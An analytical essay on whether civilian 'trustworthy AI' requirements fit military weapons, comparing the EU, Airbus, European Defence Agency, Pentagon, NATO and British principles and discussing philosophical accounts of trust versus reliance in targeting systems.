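### Sorting the requirements

Most of the European requirements suit a weapon only in part, so the table classifies each one by its main demand.

| Requirement | Placing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Carries over | Crews and civilians both suffer when a system mistakes its target or cannot stop, though an enemy makes the standard much harder to meet |
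| Fairness | Carries over | Civilians have the same claim to equal protection from errors as borrowers do, and a stronger interest in it |
| Accountability | Carries over | An army can keep records, investigate and compensate families without weakening its weapons |
| Human oversight | Protects someone else | It keeps the weapon within the commander's intentions, whereas the civilian version protects the person under decision |
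| Transparency | Protects someone else | Crews and investigators can have explanations that an army must withhold from a target before an attack |
| Privacy | Conflicts | Finding fighters among civilians means watching civilians without their consent |
| Social and environmental well-being | Conflicts | A weapon cannot benefit everyone, although limits on pollution and dangerous remnants still apply |

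The first row is correct only because the European requirement refers to unintentional harm. NIST's separate entry on safety, which explicitly refers to endangering human life, belongs with the conflicts unless one amends it in one of the ways weapons makers prefer. Privacy would move up if only data quality and security counted.

Armies might dispute this placing of accountability, because they now answer mainly to their own superiors, and in practice the requirement protects the institution more than the victims. But targeting does not require this. A commander who warns a fighter loses the target, and one who stops all surveillance can no longer tell fighters from civilians. By contrast, a government that pays a bereaved family a fair sum and tells it what went wrong loses some money and perhaps some reputation.

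## What defence organisations kept, changed and left out

Airbus tried part of the European list of requirements on a real project. The European Defence Agency adopted the whole list, then complained that such lists give engineers little help. The Pentagon, NATO and Britain each wrote a shorter list that left something out.

### The Airbus trial

Azzano and colleagues, the Airbus engineers who tried out ALTAI, started from eight possible uses of AI in the Future Combat Air System. They regarded three as fairly uncritical ethically: training operators, detecting cyberattacks and cutting costs over the system's life. They chose a more demanding use, target recognition, although their list also included threat analysis and aiming, which is closer to the killing. They then tried two of ALTAI's seven chapters on it. The claim of "full applicability" therefore rests on two of the 56 possible combinations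 of use and chapter.

The transparency and accountability chapters were also among the easier ones for an air force, which can keep logs and admit auditors without changing what its weapons do. The engineers left five chapters for later, including those on privacy and social well-being, where a weapon's purpose conflicts with the list. Several of the open problems at the end of their paper belong in those untried chapters. They worried that faster decisions might escalate a fight, because each side would see that it had less time to act. They also expected that fairly traditional deception could mislead good algorithms, and that AI-generated analyses might gain too much authority in politics.

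The figure of 90% counts the questions that make sense to ask about a system, whatever the answers turn out to be. ALTAI asks whether people whom a system may harm have a way to obtain redress. That question applies to a target recogniser, but for most people whom the software wrongly identifies, the answer would be no. Every question on the list could therefore apply to a system that does badly on all of them. The engineers published only a shortened version of their paper, without the questions or their comments on them, so outsiders cannot see which tenth they found less applicable.

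The trial shows that people who build targeting software can use ALTAI to work out what they need to document and who should be responsible for what. The engineers wrote recommendations for every question they tried. They wanted the recogniser's own developers to repeat the exercise with help in interpreting the questions, and warned that it would not be a box-ticking job. They did not claim that the recogniser had passed, so the trial is not evidence that it did.

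### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency helps EU member states develop military equipment together. In May 2025 it published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a long white paper by a working group. Ten of the 16 listed authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile manufacturer MBDA. The group praised the Airbus trial, but this is not independent confirmation because Bruno Carron, one of the Airbus engineers, worked on both documents.

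According to the working group, the agency will adopt all seven European requirements. The group recommends that everyone who designs, uses or tests defence AI follow them, and it covers five of them in separate recommendations. It kept some of the civilian wording. Under the fairness recommendation, all people should be able to use the systems, regardless of age, gender or abilities. This is sensible for a ticket machine and perhaps for maintenance software, but not for a missile launcher, which a child should not be able to operate.

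Two of the requirements have no separate recommendation. One is robustness and safety, which the group treats at length as an engineering matter, and the other is social and environmental well-being. As a result, the only harm the ten ethical recommendations name is harm to privacy. The first recommendation does require compliance with the Geneva Convention and the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, so the group acknowledged that weapons injure people but relied on the law to address it.

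The group criticises lists of values in general much more strongly. It refers to around 80 papers that list the qualities an ethical AI system should have, and finds that they mostly name the same ones. In its view, the lists are too abstract for a developer to know what to build, and they don't help when two values conflict. They also leave out what matters to "defenders", such as effectiveness, proportionality, self-protection and peacekeeping.

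The complaint about effectiveness is overstated, because validity, the first property on NIST's list, already covers whether a system does what it is for, and the Pentagon wrote effectiveness into its own principles in 2020. Armies also rarely need reminding to protect themselves. Proportionality is the serious omission. The EU guidelines mention it only in the general sense that means should fit ends, and a team could answer every question in ALTAI for a missile without weighing expected civilian deaths against the military advantage.

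The group did not fill this gap in its own method for judging how AI affects defence. The method has 31 characteristics, including surprising the opponent, reducing the cost of warfare and "decision supremacy", which means making faster and better decisions than the enemy. The group includes the preservation of human lives but does not specify whose. None of the 31 characteristics mentions proportionality or civilians.

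The white paper also separates trustworthiness from ethics. The group writes that a trustworthy system is reliable, accurate, robust and transparent, but may still act unjustly. Its example is a highly reliable credit-scoring program that perpetuates bias against some borrowers. The group is using "trustworthy" in two senses, because the guidelines the agency is adopting define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. By that definition, an unethical system cannot be trustworthy, and the biased scoring program would fail the fairness requirement.

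Most engineers probably use "trustworthy" in its narrower sense, and in that sense the warning is correct and important. A recognition system can be reliable, accurate, robust and transparent and still help kill people whom nobody had any right to attack. But an air force that buys "trustworthy" software may believe somebody has checked the ethics when the supplier has checked only the error rates.

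### Value-based engineering

Instead of starting from a list, the working group wants developers to work out the relevant values for each system. The method is called value-based engineering, and an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, sets it out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The team describes the system in plain language: what it does, its parts and data, where it begins and ends, whom it affects, and the political and social setting. The team imagines the system in use all over the world, so that it notices more of the people affected.
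2. Together with those people or their representatives, the team describes the system's good and bad effects and names the value that each effect touches. It does this with the help of three ethical theories.
3. The team defines these values more exactly and ranks them.
4. It turns each important value into an "ethical value requirement", and each requirement into either a function of the software or a rule for the organisation.
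5. It asks what could defeat each requirement and designs against the greatest risks. A threat to a core value always counts as a high risk and calls for a separate assessment of the technology.

A "Value Lead", who knows both ethics and engineering, supervises the work and records how the design incorporates each value. The engineering association IEEE accredits Value Leads for a limited period and can withdraw accreditation for misconduct.

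The method gives an engineer far more to work with than the word "safety". If a team applied it to the Airbus recogniser, someone might ask about ambulances at the second step, and the team would name protecting the wounded as a value. The resulting requirement might be that the software never proposes a vehicle that may carry a red cross. Engineers could add a detector for the emblem, and the air force could order pilots to check the raw image before firing at anything near a hospital. At the last step, the team would have to consider mud on the emblem and enemies who paint red crosses on ammunition lorries.

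The method supplies no values of its own, so its results depend heavily on who takes part. It counts anyone the system can affect as a stakeholder, including enemy soldiers and the residents of future battlefields, whom nobody can yet identify. The standard provides for advocates to speak for people who can't attend, such as minorities and the unborn. An advocate for enemy soldiers would be in an odd position inside an arms company, which would choose and pay that advocate.

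The ranking is also weak. The working group criticises lists for not resolving conflicts between values, but a ranking only records how a team resolved them. A team that ranks speed above the protection of civilians has still followed the procedure, and a certificate may require nothing more. The fifth step, by contrast, is too broad. Life is surely a core value, so every weapon would be high-risk from the start. That is true, but it does not help a ministry choose between two weapons.

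The group wants to keep ALTAI and calls for a defence version that combines the questions with value-based engineering and covers a system from procurement to training and review. It argues that a team can learn from self-assessment that it has scored two out of five without learning what to change to score four. The group therefore recommends that an expert teach people how to use the questions in their own jobs, perhaps with scenarios or games. An EU-funded project called AI4DEF has also worked on adapting ALTAI to defence.

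### The Pentagon, NATO and Britain

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, following a proposal the Defense Innovation Board had made the previous October. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board preferred "equitable" to "fair" because the department does not want fair fights. The department kept all five names but edited the text beneath them. The Board had held human beings responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems, and the department removed "outcomes". It also replaced the Board's aim of avoiding unintended bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" with a promise to minimise unintended bias, which did not mention persons. In the governable principle, it changed "unintended harm or disruption" to unintended consequences.

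After these edits, the word "harm" no longer appeared in the five principles. The new wording is arguably broader, since consequences include harm. It is also easier to accept for a department that causes harm on purpose, which no longer has to distinguish intended from unintended harm.

NATO followed in 2021 with six principles, which it reaffirmed in its revised AI strategy of 2024. Five closely resemble the American ones, though NATO uses the plainer term "bias mitigation" for "equitable". The sixth, lawfulness, is listed first and refers to international humanitarian law and human rights law. The principles do not override member states' obligations. NATO also set up a Data and AI Review Board, which develops practical tools for applying the principles.

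Britain's Ministry of Defence published its principles in 2022, in a policy called *Ambitious, safe, responsible*. They are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Harm is again included, but only if it is unexpected or unintended. Human-centricity, the most surprising principle, requires the ministry to assess a system's effects on people. The ministry's explanation says that everyone affected must be treated with respect, explicitly including the targets of military action. Neither the Pentagon nor NATO mentions targets in its principles. The ministry does not explain what respect means for a person it is about to kill, but it should at least include sparing that person needless pain.

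Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, is the November 2024 directive that puts the British principles into practice. Engineers call a system dependable if it does what it should when it is needed, and the term covers reliability, safety and ease of maintenance. Unlike "trustworthy", it does not suggest that the system is good or that the people it is used against should welcome it, so it describes a weapon more accurately. The ministry still uses the language of trust, however, and its 2022 AI strategy describes trust as an enabler of any large-scale use of AI.

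| European requirement | Pentagon (2020) | NATO (2021) | Britain (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Responsible; governable | Responsibility and accountability; governability | Responsibility |
| Technical robustness and safety | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Privacy and data governance | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Transparency | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
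| Fairness | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Social and environmental well-being | No entry | No entry | Partly in human-centricity |
| Accountability | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Added | None | Lawfulness | Respect for targets, within human-centricity |

All three organisations kept robustness and, in some form, fairness, which armies can pursue without giving up anything they want. They narrowed transparency to an understanding among their own staff. They kept the part of accountability that establishes who is in charge, but left out redress for people whom a system wrongs. None of them gave privacy its own principle. That is understandable, but when an organisation deletes a requirement its weapons would not meet, the failure no longer appears in any assessment. An auditor who works from the Pentagon's five principles,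 for example, does not have to report that a targeting program intrudes on the privacy of two million people.

### The American principles in 2026

The standing of the five American principles has been uncertain since January 2026. On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. The strategy does not mention the principles, but it includes a promise to clarify "Responsible AI" and replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

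That passage redefines the phrase to mean that the department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and must use models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Officials had 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The department's digital and AI office must also align all existing AI guidance with the strategy.

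Hegseth's list of "blockers" that the strategy sets out to eliminate includes data sharing, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. It does not include ethics, although Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers. Testing is on the list even though the reliable principle requires it throughout a system's life. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can now waive requirements that are not in a statute, and Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The principles come from a memorandum, so a rule that rests on them alone looks fairly easy to waive.

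The principles seem to survive formally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review titled *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The review still describes Responsible AI as the approach that puts the five principles into effect. It traces the principles from 2020 through a reaffirmation in May 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort to the new emphasis of January 2026, which it presents as the latest stage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the principles.

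The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, while the department reported 378 uses of AI (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials acknowledged to auditors that weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects under review included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

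The department has also issued procurement guidance reflecting the newer meaning of "responsible". In October 2026 it told its buyers how to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Both meanings include lawful use, but the older principles also called for, among other things, an explicit domain of use and a way to switch a system off. Truthful answers don't replace either requirement, since a recogniser can report its findings truthfully and still have no off switch.

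Congress could write some of this into law, so that a board that waives rules could not waive it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. The Arms Control Association reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Committee approval does not make the rules law, but a statute would bind the department in a way that its own memorandums do not.

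### The politics of trust

GAO describes the goal of Responsible AI as faster adoption of AI within lawful and ethical limits, so that soldiers take up the technology "quickly and confidently". *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an article in the journal *Critical Military Studies*, criticises this link between trust and adoption. It builds on the work of Maja Zehfuss, a scholar of international politics, who argues that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war and even to make it more violent. She holds that ethics can have this effect because people treat it as separate from politics.

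The article makes the same case about trust. Officials who ask how to make an autonomous weapon trustworthy have already assumed that somebody will build it and that their own side will use it well. They no longer ask the political questions of whom the army will use it against, for what purpose, where and when, and are left with a technical problem that engineers can solve.

The evidence comes from American, British and Australian defence documents. In the Pentagon's 2022 plan, trust "enables rapid adoption" of new technology. The Australian navy writes that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as if trust were certain to follow. All three countries contrast their own scruples with the lower standards they expect of their adversaries. Kate Devitt, a former chief scientist of an Australian research centre for autonomous systems, said that Australia should be "a strong, powerful,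 terrifying goodie". Civilian language can also reach the armed forces quite directly. In a 2020 report, Australian defence researchers took the formula "lawful, ethical and robust" from the EU's experts, made trust one of five facets of ethical military AI, and added their own checklist and risk matrix.

These quotations show that officials value trust partly because it speeds up adoption, but not that talk of trust has caused anyone to build or use a weapon. *Trusting technology to wage war* concentrates on documents that use such language prominently, so it cannot show how common the language is. It also acknowledges that it has not traced any effect on decisions or on the documents' readers.

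The American strategy of January 2026 sought AI weapons sooner and replaced the language of trust and ethics with that of lethality and dominance. Armies may therefore need the language of trust less than the critique supposes. But the blunter language did not bring back the political questions. Hegseth's strategy refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" throughout and does not discuss what the United States should fight them for.

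### Ethics washing

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, made a related charge. In April 2019, on the day the group presented its guidelines, he accused it in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* of "ethics washing", by which he meant that industry organises ethical debates to look responsible and delay binding laws. Metzinger had helped to draft "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, which included lethal autonomous weapons. By his account, members close to industry pressed to remove the phrase, and the final text used "critical concerns" instead. He still thought the guidelines were better than anything the United States or China had.

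Metzinger's charge about regulation now looks rather weak for civilian AI, since the EU passed a binding law five years later and cited the seven requirements in it. The charge holds up better for weapons, because the law exempts them, no treaty on autonomous weapons exists, and voluntary principles for military AI have multiplied. But the lists may not be the reason there is no treaty. Russia and the United States were resisting one before any of these lists appeared, and would probably have done so without them. Weapons were also never as free of binding rules as most civilian AI was in 2019.

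### Reviewing a weapon apart from the war

The best answer to the critics rests on those binding rules. International law separates whether a state may go to war from how it may fight, so an invader and the country it invades must obey the same rules on distinction, proportionality and permitted weapons. If the rules depended on who was in the right, both armies would claim to be in the right, which is why even McMahan does not want his principle written into law. The shared rules make civilians on both sides safer and let a lawyer judge a weapon without knowing which war it will be used in. The defence organisations could say that their lists leave out enemies and purposes for the same reason.

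The clearest example is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol. Under it, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering by design, and whether a commander can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. They may restrict a weapon's use, for example by permitting it only at sea. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal and expected use, not every possible abuse.

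The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. The Defense Innovation Board expected weapons with AI to go through the same process. The American and Australian governments have argued that their existing reviews are enough to ensure meaningful human control.

That is too much to ask of the reviews. Unlike a rifle, which behaves much the same everywhere, a recogniser that works in the desert may fail in a town, so reviewers need test results from places like those where the army will fight. Updates are even harder to review, because a review of last month's version is little guide to a new one that has learned to recognise tanks differently. The European Defence Agency's working group wants armies to be able to update a model overnight for the next day's mission, and Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within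 30 days of their public release. Reviewers could approve a range of changes in advance and require new tests for anything outside it, but somebody would have to run those tests overnight as well. Only a minority of states are known to review their weapons regularly, and they don't have to publish the results.

Still, the reply refutes the broadest version of the critique, which holds that assessing a weapon apart from its war is always an evasion. The Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines regardless of which side deserved to win, and casualties fell sharply in the following years.

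This argument works less well as a defence of the lists. The law's neutrality explains why they do not discuss just causes, but not why they leave out proportionality, which is a rule about how to fight. Only NATO covers proportionality in one of its principles, by naming the law that contains the rule. The question "against whom" is also partly about conduct, because it includes whom a program counts as a fighter, whose phone records it uses and which population it watches. NIST's framework already calls for organisations to record what a system is for and who will use it. A military list could add the people an army intends to use it on, so the critics are right that the omission is a choice.

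Governments already have a procedure for considering a particular arms buyer and that buyer's likely victims without judging every war. Under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, a state must refuse to export weapons if it knows that the buyer would use them for genocide or for attacks directed at civilians, and in other cases it must assess the risk of serious violations. The treaty covers tanks, aircraft, missiles and similar equipment, though, so a target recogniser sold separately as software may well fall outside it.

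## Whether a weapon can be trusted or only relied on

Britain describes the military AI it wants as "dependable", while the European experts and NIST use "trustworthy". Many philosophers would prefer the British word. They think an army can depend on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust involves something that only people, and perhaps organisations, can offer.

The distinction goes back to 1986, when the philosopher Annette Baier asked in *Trust and Antitrust* how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Baier's test is therefore whether a failure would justify a complaint of betrayal, as it would if we had trusted someone, or only disappointment,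 as when we merely relied on a person or thing.

People can also keep relying after they stop trusting. Baier mentions shoppers who must use the local shop after somebody has poisoned food there. They may no longer trust the people around them, but they can rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

In an example from Katherine Hawley, John often brings too many sandwiches to work because he is bad at judging quantities, and a colleague eats the extra ones. If John brings none one day, the colleague goes hungry but has no reason to reproach him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that the case changes if the two regularly eat together and John has described what he will bring tomorrow, because he then owes an apology if he forgets. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) use the example to distinguish two kinds of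 expectation, predicting that John will bring sandwiches and being entitled to expect it of him.

### What trust adds to reliance

Baier argued that trust differs from reliance because it depends on goodwill. People cannot look after everything they value by themselves, so they let others care for some of it and give them some discretion over how. This leaves them vulnerable, and they trust when they accept that vulnerability because they do not expect ill will. Karen Jones added in 1996 that the trusted person should be moved by the thought that somebody is counting on them.

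Goodwill is a problematic requirement for trust. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. People also trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them. In one of Baier's own examples, soldiers who lay down their arms and put out a white flag trust their enemies not to fire. Baier allowed for minimal goodwill, but Jones later worried that a notion broad enough to cover every such case would mean little more than "some positive motive", and abandoned her own account.

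Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment rather than goodwill. On her account, we trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and we rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. This fits the white flag case better, since the enemy may hate the soldiers who surrender and still belong to an army that has committed itself to sparing them.

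Russell Hardin thought self-interest could be enough to make someone trustworthy. On his view, a trustworthy person wants the relationship to continue and therefore counts the other person's interests among their own. A missile manufacturer that hopes for the next contract fits this description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* objects with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff decently only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He is reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

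A missile is a poor candidate for trust on all of these accounts, since it has no goodwill, makes no commitments and has no interest in winning the next contract. Its manufacturer might meet Hardin's and Hawley's conditions, which is one reason to distinguish trusting the manufacturer from trusting the missile.

### Ryan's argument

Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used these accounts against the European guidelines. The experts had admitted that people do not usually call machines trustworthy, but they wanted to include the technology itself, along with its makers and the wider arrangements around it. Ryan accepts that people can trust makers and organisations, and denies that they can trust the technology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

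1. Only something that people are able to trust can be trustworthy.
2. Confidence in a thing, belief in its competence and vulnerability to its failure add up to reliance. They do not yet add up to trust.
3. Trust also requires either that the other party acts from goodwill, or that it has a normative commitment and can answer for breaking it.
4. AI has no goodwill, because it feels nothing and nothing matters to it.
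5. AI cannot answer for anything, because it is not morally responsible for what it does.
6. So AI is not trustworthy, and at most it is reliable.

Ryan supports the second premise with the examples of a broken lift and a dog that tears up the couch. People may be disappointed in either, but it would be out of place to feel betrayed. He also discusses Herman Tavani's imagined case of a robot chauffeur that will not drive through a red light even though Tavani's wife needs to reach a hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no other option.

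The fourth and fifth premises seem safe for a target recogniser. Ryan wrote about narrow AI, meaning software for limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. That exception matters more now that armies also buy language models that can do a very wide range of work. But a wide range of skills is no evidence that a system cares about anyone, and doesn't make it a suitable thing to blame. The premises could still fail for some future machine, and Jones herself wrote that only agents can be trusted, "natural or artificial".

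The third premise is easier to attack because Ryan models trust on the trust between friends and partners. He considers a "rational" account, on which trust is just a prediction that someone will do as expected, but rejects it because it does not separate trust from reliance. This reason will not persuade someone who draws a less sharp distinction between the two than Ryan does.

Ryan also has a practical worry that does not depend on how "trust" is defined. If people call a machine trustworthy, they may blame it for failures and forget those who built and used it. He therefore rejects Matthias's claim that learning machines leave a responsibility gap, and wants developers and users to answer for the harm. For weapons, this matters much more than using the word correctly, because an army that says its targeting system "betrayed our trust" is blaming something that cannot be tried by court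 martial.

Metzinger, the member of the European expert group who accused it of ethics washing, put the objection more rudely, calling trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) quotes his further remark, directly relevant to weapons, that good, robust AI makes an untrustworthy government's unethical behaviour more effective.

### Whether ordinary speech is mistaken

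Soldiers say they trust their rifles, and most people would know what they mean. Juri Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) gives civilian examples, such as trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route and not trusting the vacuum robot to clean the flat properly. On accounts like Ryan's, people who talk this way are either using a metaphor or attributing a mind to the machine.

Kelp and Simion see a serious problem with reserving trust for persons. People think they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's wreck, so the theory has to explain why nearly everybody is wrong about their own attitudes. Kelp and Simion also doubt Baier's test, because believers trust in God without thinking that God could betray them. Their own account derives a machine's obligations from its function, which would mean that even a machine could betray someone.

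Other philosophers have developed accounts of trust to fit ordinary speech. For C. Thi Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without still asking whether it will come through, as climbers do with a rope. This describes a soldier's trust in an old rifle well. Viehoff notes that it also reverses the verdict on Kant, since neighbours who stopped checking would count as trusting him. An army should be wary of wanting this attitude towards targeting software, because an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may already have it, and it does not help the person targeted.

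Philip Nickel's account, which he developed for medical AI, preserves more of both positions. A doctor who gives a diagnostic program some discretion and expects it to serve its purpose trusts the program, but its designers are to blame if it fails. This answers Ryan's practical worry while still allowing people to say "trust", and it would work for weapons too.

*Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) separates three questions: whether people can trust robots, whether robots can be trustworthy, and whether people should trust them. How people talk is evidence mainly about the first. A crew may sincerely trust its drone, in some legitimate sense of the word, and still be foolish to do so.

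Viehoff's most original point is that if trust does not apply to machines, neither does distrust, and people lose a way to object to them. Ryan would say that people can still call a machine unreliable. But a farmer who lives under an armed drone may be sure it is reliable and worry that it will do what its owners want. Ryan could answer that the farmer really distrusts the owners. That is probably right if the farmer knows who they are, but less helpful if he sees only the drone.

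*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that the phrase "trustworthy AI" encourages people to see machines as more human than they are. It also finds the link between trustworthy AI and reliability poorly defined, which leaves it unclear what trusting AI should mean beyond relying on it. In 2022, Freiman expected the phrase to stay in use despite such criticism, and so far it has.

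The choice between "trust" and "rely on" also affects whether a weapon can be called honest or dishonest. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that calling someone either presupposes that there can be reasons to trust or distrust them. If pilots can only rely on software like the FCAS demonstrator, the 83% on its screen cannot be a lie, even if it is badly wrong. The engineers who chose how to display it could still have been dishonest with the pilots. The paper allows that machines themselves might count as honest if Kelp and Simion are right about machines' obligations.

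### Trusting the people around the machine

A pilot who says she trusts her targeting software may mean that she trusts the people who built and tested it. Fei Song developed this idea into a theory in 2023. Song accepts that current AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, but points out that it belongs to networks that also include people. As Kelp and Simion summarise the view, we can and should trust such a network if the members capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the other parts are reliable.

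The idea of trusting a whole network is realistic for military equipment. No pilot knows the engineers, test officers and lawyers who approved her missiles, so she has little choice but to trust the network as a whole. Ryan instead separates people from technology, saying that users of the auction site eBay trust the company and its staff but merely rely on its website and algorithms. His version is better after an accident, because investigators then have to ask which people failed and how, and blaming the network doesn't tell them.

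Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat people unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works reliably, and they mention systemic racism and sexism. Such a network could easily produce the imagined recogniser that is ten times as likely to mark a civilian by mistake in the hills as on the coast. Its engineers may have trained it on the images they had, mostly from the coast, and testers may have checked it honestly against a single error rate for the whole country. In that case everyone had goodwill and the software met its specification, so on Song's view the shepherds in the hills can and should trust the network that endangers them.

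A defender of Song could fairly reply that, in this case, real goodwill towards the shepherds would have led somebody to test the software in the hills. But even people with goodwill overlook things, especially about places they have never visited. A network needs someone whose job is to look for such errors, and Song's two conditions do not require one.

The conditions also do not specify the network's purpose. In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) observed that a death squad may consist of "wholly trustworthy" coworkers who sensibly trust one another. She concluded that the first thing to check about any trust is the enterprise it supports. If the enterprise is evil, decent people will want to destroy the trust within it.

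### What soldiers need from an autonomous weapon

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff and David Danks argue that reliance is not enough for autonomous weapons, even though it is enough for rifles and trucks. Ryan's argument, by contrast, might suggest that soldiers lose nothing by giving up trust in machines. Roff and Danks distinguish trust based on predictability, which suits all kinds of artefacts, from a deeper, interpersonal trust based on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions.

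In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the slides for a talk, Roff and Danks distinguish thin trust from thick trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do, and it works only in familiar contexts. Thick trust means knowing why it will act, which lets one anticipate its actions in new contexts too. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment, because the "why" of a rifle is purely mechanical. They need thick trust in one another, because battles change quickly and no training covers every situation. For example, a soldier who has never practised a retreat through a flooded village can still guess what her sergeant will do, because she knows what he cares about.

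The autonomous weapons Roff and Danks have in mind respond to changes around them and plan more than one step ahead. They can do this without learning in the field. Thin trust is hard to get because such a weapon may behave in new ways even in familiar places. Thick trust is hard because the weapon lacks human beliefs and desires, and soldiers rarely know what it has instead. According to the slides, more autonomy therefore leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

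In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview with the technology magazine Increment, Danks says that if he orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces, he does not know in advance how it will move or whom it will classify as hostile. To judge what it would do in a surprising situation, he would need to know what it prioritises. He adds that armies have a selfish reason for caution, because the person who deploys a weapon is usually responsible if it goes wrong.

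Roff and Danks suggest three remedies and think that armies may need all of them:

- a specialised handler, like the soldiers who work with military dogs, who knows the weapon well;
- training together with the whole unit, in boot camp or on missions where little is at stake;
- a new way of developing and buying weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

Danks also wants a human to make a go/no-go decision before each mission, since it may be impossible to recall the weapon afterwards.

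*What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card from Principles into Practice made with the defence ministry's research laboratory, passes the argument on to people who develop military AI. It lists the remedies as better operator training, transparent design and continuous assessment, and matches each to a requirement in Britain's directive on dependable AI. But it leaves out the handler and the shared training with the unit, the remedies that gave soldiers time with the weapon. People usually learn what to expect of each other by spending time together.

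Thick trust is less than what Baier meant by trust. An intelligence officer may understand an enemy general's values well enough to predict what he will do in situations new to them both, yet she does not trust him at all. Soldiers who understood a weapon's priorities perfectly could likewise predict what it would do in new situations. That might be all they need, but it would still be a kind of reliance, though an unusually well-informed one. So Ryan's claim that nobody can trust a weapon as one trusts a comrade is compatible with Roff and Danks's claim that soldiers need to know much more about a weapon than its failure rate.

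*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which develops a "humans-as-handlers" approach to opaque AI, avoids some of this confusion by dividing trust further. It builds on Malle and Ullman's study of how ordinary people use terms connected with trust, which found two groups of facets: performance trust, made up of reliability and capability, and moral trust, made up of sincerity and ethics. Relations between people usually involve both, but a weapon's reliability and capability at finding targets may reveal nothing about its moral characteristics. The paper therefore objects to rating all systems on a single scale of trustworthiness.

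That is good advice for anyone buying a recogniser, because they can ask about each facet without first settling what trust is. But it does not show that a weapon has moral characteristics to rate. It is unclear, for example, what "sincere" would mean for a missile.

### A landmine, a missile and a weapon that replans

A pressure mine explodes when enough weight presses on it. It is about as predictable as a weapon can be, and it has no discretion, so soldiers who lay mines across a road can rely on them but not trust them in Baier's sense. If a mine kills a shepherd ten years later, it has worked as designed. His family can feel betrayed only by people, such as officials who promised to clear the mines.

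The mine also shows a weakness in the idea of predictability. The soldiers knew exactly what it would do but not whom it would harm. Thin trust in a weapon should cover both, and by that standard an old minefield is very unpredictable, even though each mine in it is simple.

After a gunner picks a tank, a guided missile adjusts its course to follow the tank's movements until it hits. Its goal stays fixed, so the gunner can learn most of what she needs to know from test firings. She is disappointed if the missile misses, but if the manufacturer hid failed tests, she has good reason to feel betrayed by the manufacturer. This fits Ryan's distinction between trust and reliance, since she relies on the missile and trusts the people who made it.

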